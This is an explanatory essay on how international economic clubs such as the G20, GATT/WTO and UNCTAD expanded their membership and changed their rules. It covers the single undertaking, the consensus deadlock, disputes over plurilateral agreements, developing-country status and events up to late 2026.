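George W. Bush invited the G20's leaders to Washington in November 2008. Gordon Brown of Britain and Kevin Rudd of Australia had lobbied for a summit of this group, and Nicolas Sarkozy of France had also pressed for a summit but preferred a smaller one. Japan, Canada and Italy were less keen because a larger forum would dilute their influence, according to Dobson. Bush used the G20 largely because it already existed. Nobody reopened the membership list, so the heads of government at the main economic summit came from the members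 that finance officials had chosen in a few weeks in 1999.

At Pittsburgh in September 2009, the leaders named the G20 "the premier forum for our international economic cooperation". Reuters' *G20 ends reign of G7 in Pittsburgh* (2009) described this as the end of the G7's long dominance. Bery and colleagues think the G20 probably saved the world from a depression, but they stress that national measures mattered most.

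### What the newcomers gained

The G20's emerging economies soon gained seats in other clubs, including the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had set up in 1999 to bring together central bankers and regulators. In March 2009 the Forum invited the 11 G20 countries that were not yet members, along with Spain and the European Commission (Financial Stability Forum, 2009). Its chairman, Mario Draghi, said it had to include the leading emerging economies "to be effective and retain legitimacy" (Reuters, *Türkiye to join Financial Stability Forum*, 2009). The next month it became the Financial Stability Board.

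The Basel Committee, which sets standards for how much capital banks must hold, had 13 member countries, all of them European or in the G7. That same March, it invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, South Korea, Mexico and Russia to join, following a call from the G20's leaders (Basel Committee 2009). In June it added the remaining five G20 countries, Hong Kong and Singapore, which brought it to 27 members. These bodies admitted their new members in about three months, whereas OECD candidates spend years on the process. The existing members needed the newcomers' cooperation quickly, and they were in a weak position to demand reforms first because the crisis had started in their own banks.

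Change came much more slowly at the IMF, where a member's quota (its financial subscription) largely determines its votes. In 2010 the G20's finance ministers agreed to double the quotas, shift about six percentage points of the total to emerging and developing countries, and cut European seats on the board by two. The IMF's governors approved the package that December and hoped to have it in force by October 2012. But parts of it needed acceptance by countries with 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 17 per cent, could block them. Congress did not approve the package until December 2015. It took effect in January 2016 and left the American veto in place.

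### Whether they changed the rules

Kirton reported that some critics were already warning in 1999 that the G20 would merely win wider acceptance for the G7's ideas. The new group did copy the G7's informal way of working, with no charter and no votes. But the G7 made a real concession on the chair. It had planned to keep the position for the first few terms, but India took over from Canada in 2002, and the chair then rotated among regions. Hosting of the leaders' summits was shared less evenly at first, with G7 countries hosting the first four.

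To assess how much influence hosting the G20 gives emerging economies, Bery and colleagues compared the priorities these hosts announced with the declarations leaders eventually signed. In 2012, leaders promised action on all five of Mexico's priorities, including IMF governance and volatile commodity prices. Russia, the host in 2013, kept jobs and investment high on the agenda, but reform of the international financial system became less prominent. This comparison can overstate a host's influence, because a host can choose priorities that others will accept, and a promise in a declaration may have little effect. For example, leaders endorsed IMF reform in Mexico, but the US Congress did not approve it until more than three years later.

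On economic policy more broadly, Bery and colleagues conclude that the G7's concerns dominated. Emerging economies complained that very loose monetary policy in rich countries was destabilising their currencies, but their complaints had little effect. In 2019 an American again took over the World Bank and a European the IMF. The newcomers were weak partly because their interests differed and they rarely agreed on a common position.

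The emerging members also carried out fewer of the G20's promises than the advanced ones. Researchers at the University of Toronto score compliance from −1, for no action, to 1, for full compliance. Between 2008 and 2016, the advanced members averaged 0.61 and the emerging ones 0.33, weighted by the size of their economies. The early agenda resembled the G7's, which may explain some of the gap. For the 2016 summit, which China hosted, the emerging members scored higher than the advanced ones, mainly because the American score had fallen.

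The newcomers often weren't behind the G20's worst disputes, which is evidence against the idea that enlargement made agreement harder. The G7 members split over government spending soon after the London summit of April 2009. At Hamburg in 2017, every G20 member except the United States declared the Paris climate agreement irreversible. Dobson attributes the breakdown of consensus in that period to the first Trump administration, not to the inclusion of emerging economies.

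### Supporters without seats

The G7 kept meeting after Pittsburgh, and losing Russia made its membership more uniform. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it ran the Hiroshima AI process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G20 had already endorsed broader AI principles in 2019. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for governments that support the Hiroshima process, which let the G7 gather support without admitting new members. The group started with 49 countries and regions.

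Friends can endorse the G7's texts and discuss how to apply them, but joining gives them no seat at the G7 and no veto over its later texts. The arrangement therefore widens support without adding governments that can block a decision. Friends commit to little, because the code is voluntary and joining creates no binding duty. A longer list of supporters also does not by itself mean that more states do sustained work on AI governance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that only a few states take a continuous part in the most significant international work on AI, despite the large number of initiatives.

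### The African Union and South Africa

The G20 admitted its first new member in 2023, 24 years after it was founded, when its leaders invited the African Union to join at their New Delhi summit. The union has 55 member states, so a single seat gave some representation to most of a continent that previously had only one country in the group. Admitting a regional bloc lets a club that wants to stay small represent many more countries while adding only one seat.

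Membership has since given South Africa little protection from exclusion. Donald Trump boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, then announced that South Africa would not be invited to the next summit, to be held at his golf club in Doral, near Miami. His administration accuses South Africa of persecuting its white minority, which South Africa and independent experts deny, and objects to its genocide case against Israel. The two governments also quarrelled over the handover of the G20 presidency, for which Washington offered to send only an embassy official, according to Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026).

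A G20 host can decline to invite a member, but it cannot cancel a membership on its own. *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* (Sunny K S, 2026) describes the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta on 30 October 2026, where South Africa was absent and Poland, which wants to join and has American backing, was a guest. Russia's foreign minister attended, and the hosts dropped the group photograph because European ministers refused to pose with him. Joe Biden had said in 2022 that Russia should leave the G20, but China objected, and Russia stayed. In the G7, by contrast, every other member had wanted Russia out.

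Friendship with the host therefore helped decide who took part in 2026, much as the alliance view would predict. But the preference was Washington's, not the group's. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked the United States to invite South Africa, and that the South African ambassador said his government had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the 2027 host.

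December's Miami summit will be smaller in other ways. Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026), in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, reported on 3 December that the heads of the three institutions are not on the guest list. The IMF and the World Bank have, however, had places at the finance ministers' meetings since 1999. Ukraine, a guest at earlier summits, was not invited, according to The News International's *Ukraine faces a new diplomatic setback ahead of G20 summit* (2026). Sources quoted in The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) said in July that Washington saw the event mainly as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. South Africa maintains that it is still a full member and plans to attend in 2027. Britain can restore South Africa's place that year simply by sending the usual invitation.

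## From optional codes to one package for all WTO members

GATT's founders made their treaty hard to amend, and amending it became almost impossible as the membership grew. When members wanted new rules in the 1970s, they wrote side agreements that each government could sign or ignore. In 1995 they replaced most of these with a package that every WTO member had to accept. The founders' main rules survived both changes, but members have since found it very hard to add to them.

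### Why the Tokyo Round produced side codes

By the 1970s members had cut tariffs so far that other barriers mattered more. A government could still hold back foreign goods by subsidising its own producers, setting product standards that only they met, or buying only from them. Members negotiated over these barriers in the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979.

Writing the results into GATT would have meant amending it. A change to the most-favoured-nation clause required acceptance by every member, and a change to other parts of the treaty required acceptance by two-thirds, as Price (1992) explained in *New Institutional Developments in GATT*. GATT had more than 80 members by 1979, so even an amendment to those other parts would have needed more than 50 acceptances, and it would have bound only the governments that accepted it. In late May 1979, six weeks after the results opened for signature, 25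 countries had signed, counting the nine members of the European Community separately. One of them, Bulgaria, did not belong to GATT. Argentina was the only signatory from Latin America and Japan the only one from Asia, and no African country had signed.

*The Road from GATT to MTO* (Patterson and Patterson, 1994) reports that negotiators saw the obstacles to amending GATT as "virtually insurmountable". They therefore drew up separate agreements, which became known as codes and bound only the governments that signed them. GATT (1985) counted nine. Six dealt with subsidies, dumping (selling abroad below the home price), customs valuation, import licences, product standards and government procurement. The other three covered beef, dairy products and civil aircraft.

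The codes left the founders' text intact, but members had already departed from that text without changing it. In 1961 they negotiated an arrangement on cotton textiles that let importing countries use quotas and discriminate between suppliers, both of which GATT prohibited. Patterson and Patterson note that the United States needed the arrangement to get Congress to approve its part in the next trade round. The most powerful founder therefore helped weaken the founders' rules before most of the newcomers had joined.

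### Whether non-signatories could claim the benefits

The codes led to a dispute over most-favoured-nation treatment. If a government gave better treatment to the other signatories of a code, GATT seemed to require it to give the same treatment to all members, including those that had refused to sign. Signatories complained that the others were getting the benefits without accepting the obligations.

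The subsidies code required governments to prove harm before taxing subsidised imports. The United States had been taxing them without such proof under its old law. If it applied the new test only to goods from signatories, exporters in other countries could face a tax that rivals in signatory countries avoided. If it applied the test to all countries' goods, governments would have less reason to sign the code and limit their own subsidies.

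GATT members addressed the problem in *Action by the Contracting Parties on the Multilateral Trade Negotiations* (November 1979). They declared that the codes did not affect the existing rights of non-signatories, including most-favoured-nation treatment, and let non-signatories follow the code committees as observers. The text favoured non-signatories, but it did not list which of the codes' benefits those rights covered, so governments could still disagree case by case. Each code also had its own dispute procedure, and these often differed.

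The codes partly matched the design that Gilligan's model supports, since states took on different duties inside one broad treaty. But in that model a reluctant state still contributes something, whereas under the codes it could contribute nothing and still claim a share of the benefits. The signatories therefore had a reason to want everyone bound by the same rules.

### How two members imposed a single package

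Ministers opened the Uruguay Round at Punta del Este in 1986 and declared that its results would be treated as a "single undertaking", meaning that members would accept all the agreements in the package or none. The agenda now included services, intellectual property and investment rules as well as goods.

Developing countries had some reason to think they could still refuse the parts they disliked. Raghavan (1990) reported in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* that the phrase appeared only in the part of the declaration about goods. India had also stated for the record that launching the talks on goods and services together created no legal link between their results, and the European Community did not challenge this. Many developing countries took little part in the talks on the new subjects, and some of their diplomats said privately that they would not sign the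 agreements.

An amendment to GATT could not easily have removed that choice, because it would have bound only the members that accepted it, although a two-thirds majority might have invited the rest to withdraw. The United States and the European Community found another way, which the legal scholar Richard Steinberg has described in two articles. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) argues that members bargained under the rules when they launched trade rounds, but on the basis of power when they closed them. The two largest economies shaped the result, although the consensus rule made every government look equal.

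*The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009) describes a plan that the United States and the Community agreed on in 1991 and at first called "the power play". They would leave the GATT of 1947 and sign GATT 1994, a new treaty with the same substance but a separate legal existence. They would then owe most-favoured-nation treatment only to countries that had accepted all the WTO's multilateral agreements.

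Suppose a country exported shoes to the United States and did not want the agreement on intellectual property. Under the old GATT, it could refuse to join that agreement and its shoes would still face the same American tariff as other members' shoes. After the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT, the country could remain a member, but either of them could raise its tariff on the shoes without breaking the treaty.

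The two governments needed each other for this. According to Steinberg, the United States produced about 65 per cent of GATT members' combined output in the early years, but less than 40 per cent by 1973, when the Community's share had passed 20 per cent. A country that lost guaranteed access to one of these markets might have managed with the other.

Evidence from the time supports much of this account. In October 1990, a year before the date Steinberg gives, Raghavan reported that both governments had circulated papers on how to bring the results into force. The Community thought leaving GATT would be unwise at that stage, but it wrote that if too few countries accepted the results, the idea of leaving could be "used as a leverage to achieve a desirable balance of rights and obligations".

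The partners disagreed more than the phrase "power play" suggests. When GATT's director-general circulated a full draft in December 1991, the United States was the only negotiating country to strongly oppose the new organisation it proposed. Patterson and Patterson explain that Washington supported the organisation's aims but objected to details, such as letting a majority of members issue binding interpretations of the rules. It later accepted a revised version, and the WTO opened in January 1995.

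The package revised five of the nine Tokyo codes, those on subsidies, dumping, customs valuation, import licences and standards, and made them compulsory. The other four, on procurement, aircraft, beef and dairy, stayed optional, and members ended the beef and dairy codes in 1997. GATT 1994 also removed the founders' old right to keep laws that conflicted with the treaty, apart from an exception that protected American coastal shipping.

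GATT's obligations became much deeper after its membership had grown more than fivefold, although the voting model implies that a treaty under consensus stays as deep as its founders made it. The model covers only changes that members make from inside a treaty, whereas the United States and the Community could leave GATT and take most of its value with them.

### Whether developing countries made a bargain

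Developing countries also stood to gain from the package. Rich countries had kept much of their trade in textiles and farm goods outside GATT's normal rules, and the Uruguay Round brought both under those rules. Importers agreed to phase out their textile quotas over ten years and to accept limits on farm subsidies. A country that exported clothing or food could reasonably accept new rules on patents and services in return.

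The trade lawyer Robert Hudec thought the exchange was much less equal. Patterson and Patterson quote him as saying that, under the all-or-nothing package, rich countries would compensate developing countries for their concessions "simply by agreeing not to destroy the market access they already have". An American negotiator told Patterson and Patterson that it was about time developing countries made up for their past free rides.

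Patterson and Patterson found no evidence that developing countries tried to block the new organisation or to negotiate major changes to the draft. That could mean they were satisfied, or that they saw no point in resisting. It is more informative to compare this with 1979, when the codes were optional and few developing countries signed them at the outset. Nearly every GATT member accepted compulsory versions of five codes, along with new agreements on services and intellectual property, once refusal threatened its access to the largest markets.

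Some of that change had other causes, since governments such as Mexico's had turned towards freer trade on their own in the 1980s. The promise on textiles and agriculture probably explains why many countries wanted the round to succeed. The threat of withdrawal mattered because it kept them from taking that deal and refusing the rest.

### The Doha Round and the Appellate Body

The single undertaking made later agreements harder to reach. Before 1995, large economies mainly traded concessions with one another, and most developing countries received the benefits without opening their own markets much. Once the rules bound everyone, developing countries also began to demand more. In the Doha Round, which opened in 2001, they wanted better market access for products they chose, but farmers and steelmakers in Europe and the United States were well organised to oppose it.

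Steinberg adds that developing countries had learned to keep their coalitions together. In earlier rounds, a rich country could break up a coalition by offering one member a better deal on a single product. In the Doha Round, coalitions combined many demands into one position, so each member had several reasons to stay. The coalitions could block what rich countries wanted, although they could not force those countries to agree to their demands.

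The United States and the Community had also weakened their main threat by signing separate trade agreements. By 2009 the Community's agreements covered about 40 countries, and the United States had agreements with 15. Many of these partners would keep their access to the two markets even if both left the WTO. Steinberg concluded that the two could not repeat what they had done in 1991. The round ended in stalemate six years later.

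The WTO replaced the losing side's old power to block a ruling with a right to appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members. WTO members fill its vacancies by consensus, and the United States began blocking new appointments in 2017. In December 2019 the court fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. A government that loses a dispute can still appeal, and the ruling has no legal force while the appeal waits to be heard.

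Washington complained that the court had gone beyond the rules members had agreed to. The stalled negotiations may have contributed to this. Steinberg argued in 2009 that the court was settling questions that governments had failed to settle, and that members were too divided to correct it. Developing countries together blocked proposals that would have reduced the court's independence. But the United States could stop appointments to the court alone.

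### The investment agreement that 131 members want

A plurilateral agreement is a WTO agreement that binds only the members that sign it. It is the closest thing the WTO has to a Tokyo code, and many governments hoped to use such agreements to get around the deadlock. But the WTO's founding agreement lets members add a new one only by consensus, so even members that would not be bound by it can block it.

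The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement has come closest to being added to the WTO's rules. It would make governments publish their rules for foreign investors and simplify their paperwork. It does not open any sector to foreign firms or let investors sue governments, as Sauvant and Aggarwal (2026) stress in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*. The agreement has 131 participants, or 79 per cent of the WTO's members, including 94 developing economies. Supporters have proposed adding it twelve times since February 2024, and at least one member has blocked it each time, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

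By the ministerial conference of March 2026, South Africa and Turkey had withdrawn their objections, and only India blocked the agreement. India maintains that investment is outside the WTO's mandate and that deals among some members undermine a system meant for all. Critics reply that the agreement calls for reforms India has already made. In *India's WTO Paradox*, Mehta (2026) argues that India's position clashes with its own domestic programme.

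India's more general worry has some basis in the history of the Tokyo codes. Five of the codes became compulsory in revised form in 1995, even for governments that had declined to sign them in 1979. Supporters of today's plurilateral agreements also hope these will eventually apply to every member. A government that expects an optional agreement to become compulsory has a reason to block it early, even if it could accept its contents.

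India shifted its position slightly in September 2026, when it proposed principles for safeguards that could let plurilateral agreements into the WTO, but it left the safeguards themselves for later negotiation. The proposal came days after a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, whose declaration had called for "appropriate pathways" for such agreements. The 131 supporters had also undercut India's claim to speak for developing countries. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India has softened its position or only wants to look more flexible.

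Without waiting for the other members, a group of 67 participants has concluded an agreement on electronic commerce. WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala agreed to act as its depositary, the official who keeps the signed texts. Members have not agreed to add it to the WTO's rules, so the participants are using interim arrangements. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status, while Singapore and China defended the arrangements. In effect, the participants have gone back to the method of 1979, but this time other members dispute whether the organisation may store the documents.

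### Yaoundé and the talks since

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. They spent a day discussing how to reform the WTO and produced "no meaningful outcome", according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). The ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions also lapsed.

Talks resumed in Geneva under four ambassadors. The talks cover decision-making, basic principles such as non-discrimination, unfair competition, and development, including a dispute over who should still get special treatment as a developing country. The ambassadors' reports in October described plenty of activity, but an expert quoted in Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found them "soul destroying reading". Several small delegations complained that there were too many meetings to attend.

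On 30 November Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive bargaining had not yet resumed in any area of negotiation, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). She wants them to use 2027 to prepare results for the next ministerial conference, due in 2028. Members planned to review the reform talks again on 9 December.

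### Too many members or a few powerful ones

The size of the membership is one possible explanation for the deadlock. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, a club of 23 would approve it 79 per cent of the time, and a club of 166 only 19 per cent.

But the governments that have blocked the WTO's main decisions are not a random sample of its members.

| Blocked decision | Members that blocked it | When they joined GATT |
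|---|---|---|
| Appointments to the Appellate Body | United States | Founder |
| Extension of the ban on duties on electronic transmissions, March 2026 | Brazil and Turkey | Brazil was a founder; Turkey joined in 1951 |
| Investment agreement, March 2026 | India | Founder |

Turkey joined GATT in 1951, four years after its founding, and South Africa, which earlier opposed the investment agreement, was a founder too. The Doha Round had no single opponent, but the United States, the European Community, Brazil and India led the bargaining. All of them except the Community had signed GATT in 1947. If GATT had admitted no one after 1951 and had still decided by consensus, every government in the table would have had the same veto.

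Members have also reached consensus since the WTO became very large. They agreed to simplify customs procedures in 2013 and to limit fishing subsidies in 2022, when the WTO had 164 members. Small states rarely hold out alone, probably because larger ones can pressure them. This fits Steinberg's view that consensus gives powerful members more weight than the formal rule suggests.

The number of members still matters in less visible ways. The coalitions of the Doha Round drew strength from the many developing countries that had joined since 1947. A member that objects openly may also spare others from having to object. Only India blocked the investment agreement in March, but 34 other members had not joined the agreement either. In October the 64-member African, Caribbean and Pacific group circulated a paper that dealt only with limiting the damage plurilateral agreements might do, although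 40 of the group's members take part in the investment agreement. A larger membership also makes it harder for anyone to force an agreement through, as the United States and the Community did when they held most of the market.

On this evidence, disagreement among a few large members explains most of the deadlock since 1995, and the size of the membership makes it harder to break. Under the consensus rule, either problem can block a decision completely. The 131 supporters of the investment agreement would be enough for even a three-quarters majority. Yet members, including those whose proposals the rule has defeated, broadly agree that they should keep deciding by consensus.

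The most-favoured-nation clause has lasted for the same reason, even though the United States, its main author, has turned against it. In October 2026 the United States told members that reforming the clause is one of its priorities, and urged them to discuss reform outside the WTO as well as inside it (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). The United States can ignore the clause or leave the WTO, but changing the clause would take the consent of all 166 members.

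## UNCTAD and lighter duties for developing countries

Since 1971, GATT members have allowed a large exception to the most-favoured-nation clause without amending it. Rich members may charge developing countries lower tariffs than they charge one another, and developing countries may take on lighter obligations. The exception came out of a campaign by governments that thought GATT served them badly. In 1964 they used their numbers in the United Nations to set up a rival body, the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD).

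### The complaint against GATT

Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who had led the UN's economic commission for Latin America, developed a theory behind the complaint. He divided the world economy into an industrial centre and a periphery that exported food and raw materials. According to *UNCTAD at 50* (Toye 2014), a history that UNCTAD commissioned, Prebisch thought commodity prices rose faster than industrial prices in a boom but fell so much further in a slump that they finished the cycle relatively lower. Industrial workers' unions resisted wage cuts, which helped to hold up the price of manufactures. A country that sold coffee and bought tractors would therefore have to sell more coffee for each tractor over time.

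The UN wanted developing economies to be growing by at least 5 per cent a year by 1970. In his report to the 1964 conference, *Towards a New Trade Policy for Development* (UNCTAD, 1964), Prebisch estimated that their imports would then have to grow by about 6 per cent a year, because new investment needs a lot of imported equipment. But the volume of their exports had grown by only 4 per cent a year in the 1950s, and falling prices had held the growth in what those exports could buy to under 2 per cent.

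If a country's exports just pay for its imports at the start, and imports then grow by 6 per cent a year and exports by 4 per cent, the exports would pay for only 83 per cent of the imports after ten years. If the exports' buying power grew by 2 per cent a year, they would pay for 68 per cent. Prebisch estimated in his report that the gap for all developing countries could reach about $20 billion by 1970.

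Selling more to rich countries would have narrowed the gap, but those countries protected the goods that poor countries were best placed to sell. Western European governments had tightened their limits on farm imports while relaxing those on industrial goods. When several Asian countries began to export cheap textiles, Britain, Canada and the United States threatened to use GATT's anti-dumping rules against them, and the exporters agreed to "voluntary" limits on their sales.

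GATT's tariff talks did little about this. Large industrial countries mostly exchanged cuts on goods they sold to one another and expected an equal concession for each cut. Prebisch argued that equal concessions made no sense between rich and poor countries. If a rich country cut its tariff on shoes, a poor country short of foreign currency would spend its extra export earnings on imports such as machinery. Rich countries would therefore export more even without a concession in return. If the poor country had to cut its own tariffs as well, its imports would rise further and the gap would open again.

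Economists have argued ever since about whether commodity prices tend to fall relative to industrial ones, and British officials thought at the time that Prebisch was "far from having proved his case". The complaint about closed markets had better support. In 1957 GATT had commissioned a panel of economists under Gottfried Haberler, which confirmed that rich countries' barriers were an important cause of developing countries' trade problems. Prebisch also blamed developing countries for some of their difficulties, because several had tariffs much higher than they needed to offset their higher costs.

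### How a conference became an organisation

Many poor countries did not want to join what they saw as "a rich man's club", as Toye puts it. But they were becoming a majority in the UN, whose membership rose from 60 in the mid-1950s to 99 in 1960, mainly because former colonies joined. The Soviet Union also supported them and repeatedly called for a world trade conference. In July 1962, 36 developing countries met in Cairo and asked for one. The United States had opposed the conference but gave way, apparently because it could not stop it and did not want to push these countries towards Moscow.

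The conference met in Geneva from 23 March to 16 June 1964, according to the United Nations (2014), and 120 countries took part. Prebisch, its secretary-general, wanted agreements to support commodity prices, lower tariffs on developing countries' manufactures, and new loans for countries whose export earnings fell. The developing countries voted together and could win any vote, but they had no way to make an outvoted government lower a tariff or lend money, and the conference settled none of the three proposals. Prebisch said afterwards that it had changed "nothing of importance" in trade policy.

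The conference did create a permanent institution, after a long argument about voting. Richard Gardner, who negotiated for the rich countries, objected that six countries did 70 per cent of world trade and should not have to obey a majority in which each country had one vote. Prebisch proposed a compromise. The conference would meet every three years and have a standing board and its own staff, but the main groups of countries would negotiate with one another instead of relying on majority votes. The developing countries were angry at this proposal but eventually accepted it. On 15 June they issued a joint declaration as the Group of 77, the bloc through which developing countries still coordinate their positions in the UN. The General Assembly approved UNCTAD as a permanent body that December.

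### What GATT offered in reply

GATT's members began to respond before UNCTAD existed. By January 1963 the conference was certain to take place. In May GATT's ministers adopted a programme to help developing countries' exports and started work on an amendment to the treaty. They had been discussing the problem since 1957 with little result, so the prospect of a rival probably made them act faster. In February 1963 the IMF announced a loan facility for countries with falling export earnings, an idea it had resisted for ten years.

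Over the next 16 years GATT's members made three changes for developing countries.

| Change | What rich members had to do | What it only encouraged or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Part IV of GATT, 1965 | Consult members that complained about their barriers, and explain their reasons | Lowering barriers to developing countries' exports and adding no new ones |
| Waiver for tariff preferences, 1971 | Report any scheme they introduced and consult members that it harmed | Charging lower tariffs on developing countries' goods for ten years |
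| Enabling Clause, 1979 | Not seek concessions that conflicted with a developing country's needs | Lower tariffs with no time limit, lighter duties on other trade barriers, and extra help for the poorest countries |

Members approved Part IV in February 1965, and it took effect in June 1966. Its main article requires rich members to give "high priority" to reducing barriers, but only "to the fullest extent possible". Most rich countries had refused to accept commitments without a phrase like this. According to the WTO's *Article XXXVII Commitments*, the drafting committee recognised that the phrase would let each government judge its own case. It therefore added that only "compelling reasons", which might be legal ones, could excuse a government.

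Two disputes over Chilean apples show how little this wording required. In 1980 a GATT panel found that the European Community's limits on importing the apples broke an ordinary GATT rule. It did not find a breach of Part IV, because it could not establish that the Community had failed to make serious efforts to avoid the limits. In 1989 a second panel reviewed new limits and could not find that the Community had made appropriate efforts to avoid them. It still did not rule on Part IV, because Part IV's commitments applied to measures that other GATT rules permitted, and the new limits already broke those rules.

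Part IV should therefore have mattered most for measures that were otherwise legal, such as emergency limits on imports that harm domestic producers. But according to the WTO, by 1978 no government had relied on it to exempt developing countries from such limits. Part IV also left out tariff preferences, which many developing countries had hoped to include.

Tariff preferences for developing countries conflicted with the most-favoured-nation clause. The United States opposed them until April 1967, when President Johnson accepted them at a summit with Latin American leaders. Toye connects the change to Johnson's growing isolation over the war in Vietnam. UNCTAD's second conference agreed on the principle in 1968, and 18 rich countries settled the arrangements at UNCTAD in 1970.

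GATT's members then waived the most-favoured-nation clause for these schemes. A waiver needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must come from more than half the members, whereas amending the clause needs every member's agreement. Members approved this waiver by 48 votes to none. The decision, GATT's *Generalized System of Preferences* (1971), refers to the arrangements drawn up in UNCTAD, which is the clearest evidence of UNCTAD's influence. It also notes the rich countries' statement that the preferences were temporary and not "a binding commitment".

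Nobody could require rich countries to grant preferences, so they designed the schemes to suit themselves. The American scheme did not start until 1976. It left out textiles, clothing, footwear, watches and some steel and electronics, and it phased out benefits as imports grew. The European Community excluded fewer goods but set ceilings on imports. Many exporters never claimed the lower tariffs because the rules for proving where a product came from were complicated.

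The 1979 decision, GATT's *Differential and More Favourable Treatment Reciprocity and Fuller Participation of Developing Countries*, gave preferences a lasting legal basis and soon became known as the Enabling Clause. A GATT draft from that year records that some delegations had wanted to write it into the treaty, while others preferred a decision. Members chose the decision, which avoided the amendment procedure. But the clause says only that members "may" give better treatment. Its firmest promise is that rich members will not seek concessions from developing countries that are inconsistent with those countries' needs. In return, developing countries agreed to take on more obligations as their economies improved, but the text has no test for when that should happen.

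### Why governments kept bargaining over tariffs in GATT

Developing countries had a majority of the votes in UNCTAD, but only rich countries could lower the tariffs on their own markets. They preferred to do so in GATT, where they could ask other large traders for concessions in return. George Ball, the US official in charge of economic diplomacy, advised President Kennedy in November 1963 to protect GATT from efforts to replace it. He could accept a separate organisation for developing countries' trade, but not one that took over GATT's work. At Geneva the rich countries insisted on negotiating tariffs on developing countries' manufactures in the Kennedy Round, the GATT talks that lasted from 1964 to 1967.

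UNCTAD's method of negotiating also slowed bargaining. Each group had to agree on its own position before talking to the others, and it often settled on what its most extreme members wanted. By November 1966 UNCTAD was spending almost 60 per cent of its budget on meetings. The developing countries were also divided on preferences. African countries with special access to Europe wanted to keep it, which Latin American countries resented.

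UNCTAD had more success where no other body was already in charge. Groups of shipping lines, known as liner conferences, had long fixed freight rates and kept out the new fleets of developing countries. UNCTAD members adopted a code to regulate them in 1974, and it took effect in 1983. UNCTAD also brokered an agreement in 1972 to stabilise the price of cocoa, but the United States stayed out, and the agreement never operated because the market price stayed above the level that would have triggered it.

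At least 40 of the dissatisfied governments, most of them former colonies, still joined GATT in the 1960s. Some pressed for change through UNCTAD while belonging to GATT. A rival body can evidently push a club to change its rules without taking over the club's work. But GATT's rich members mostly gave concessions that they could limit or withdraw, and they kept control of the talks on binding tariff cuts.

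### Who counts as a developing country

The WTO agreements now contain about 150 provisions on special and differential treatment, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*. Some give developing countries more time to apply a rule, some let them make smaller commitments, and others offer help with applying the rules. The Uruguay Round's agriculture deal did both of the first two. Rich countries had to cut their farm tariffs by an average of 36 per cent over six years, and developing countries by 24 per cent over ten. The least developed countries did not have to cut theirs. Many other provisions are vague, and in the 2001 Doha declaration members agreed to review all the special treatment provisions to make them "more precise, effective and operational".

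Members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. According to the WTO's *Part IV Trade and Development*, the committee that drafted Part IV discussed a definition in 1964, but some of its members thought one was neither necessary nor feasible at that stage. The WTO agreements still contain no legal definition, according to Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country in the WTO*, published by Sweden's National Board of Trade.

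A country that declares itself developing does not automatically get every benefit. Each rich government chooses which countries receive its tariff preferences, and the UN decides which countries count as least developed. Existing members can also deny a new member some of the lighter duties when they negotiate its entry, as they did with China.

The United States began a campaign against self-declared status in January 2019 with a paper called *An Undifferentiated WTO*. The next month it proposed that a member should lose special treatment in future negotiations if it met any one of four tests:

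- it belonged to the OECD or was in talks to join;
- it belonged to the G20;
- the World Bank classed it as a high-income country;
- it accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of world trade in goods.

Two of the four tests depended on membership of other clubs. The G20 test would have applied to India and Indonesia, where incomes were far below those of most rich countries. WTO members did not adopt the proposal, but some governments made concessions separately. In March 2019 Brazil agreed to start giving up special treatment in WTO negotiations, and the United States backed its bid to join the OECD. In October 2019 South Korea said it would not seek special treatment in future talks.

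China followed in September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced that it would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Fortune (2025) reported that this removed an obstacle to agreeing on WTO reform with the United States. But China kept its existing provisions and its developing-country status. A Chinese official said that China "will always be a developing country" and called status and special treatment "related but distinct", according to AP's *China gives up developing-country benefits to boost WTO in face of Trump tariffs*.

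China's promise did not end the dispute, because the United States objects to any member's right to classify itself. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *How GTP and TESSD helped make sense of WTO's MC14* (2026) describes how, at the Yaoundé ministerial in March 2026, the United States blamed self-declared developing-country status for the WTO's dysfunction, while China warned that outside criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members. A draft text on reform covered special treatment but left substantive recommendations to the next ministerial, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). India also asked that developing countries get 25 years to adjust to new limits on fishing subsidies.

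### Whether lighter duties helped

Rose (2004), in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, tested the effects of GATT membership and tariff preferences on trade, using data on 175 countries over about 50 years. Rose predicted how much two countries should trade from their size, distance apart and other ties, then checked whether members traded more than predicted. There was little evidence that GATT or WTO members traded more than outsiders, but trade was roughly twice as high when a rich country gave a developing one tariff preferences.

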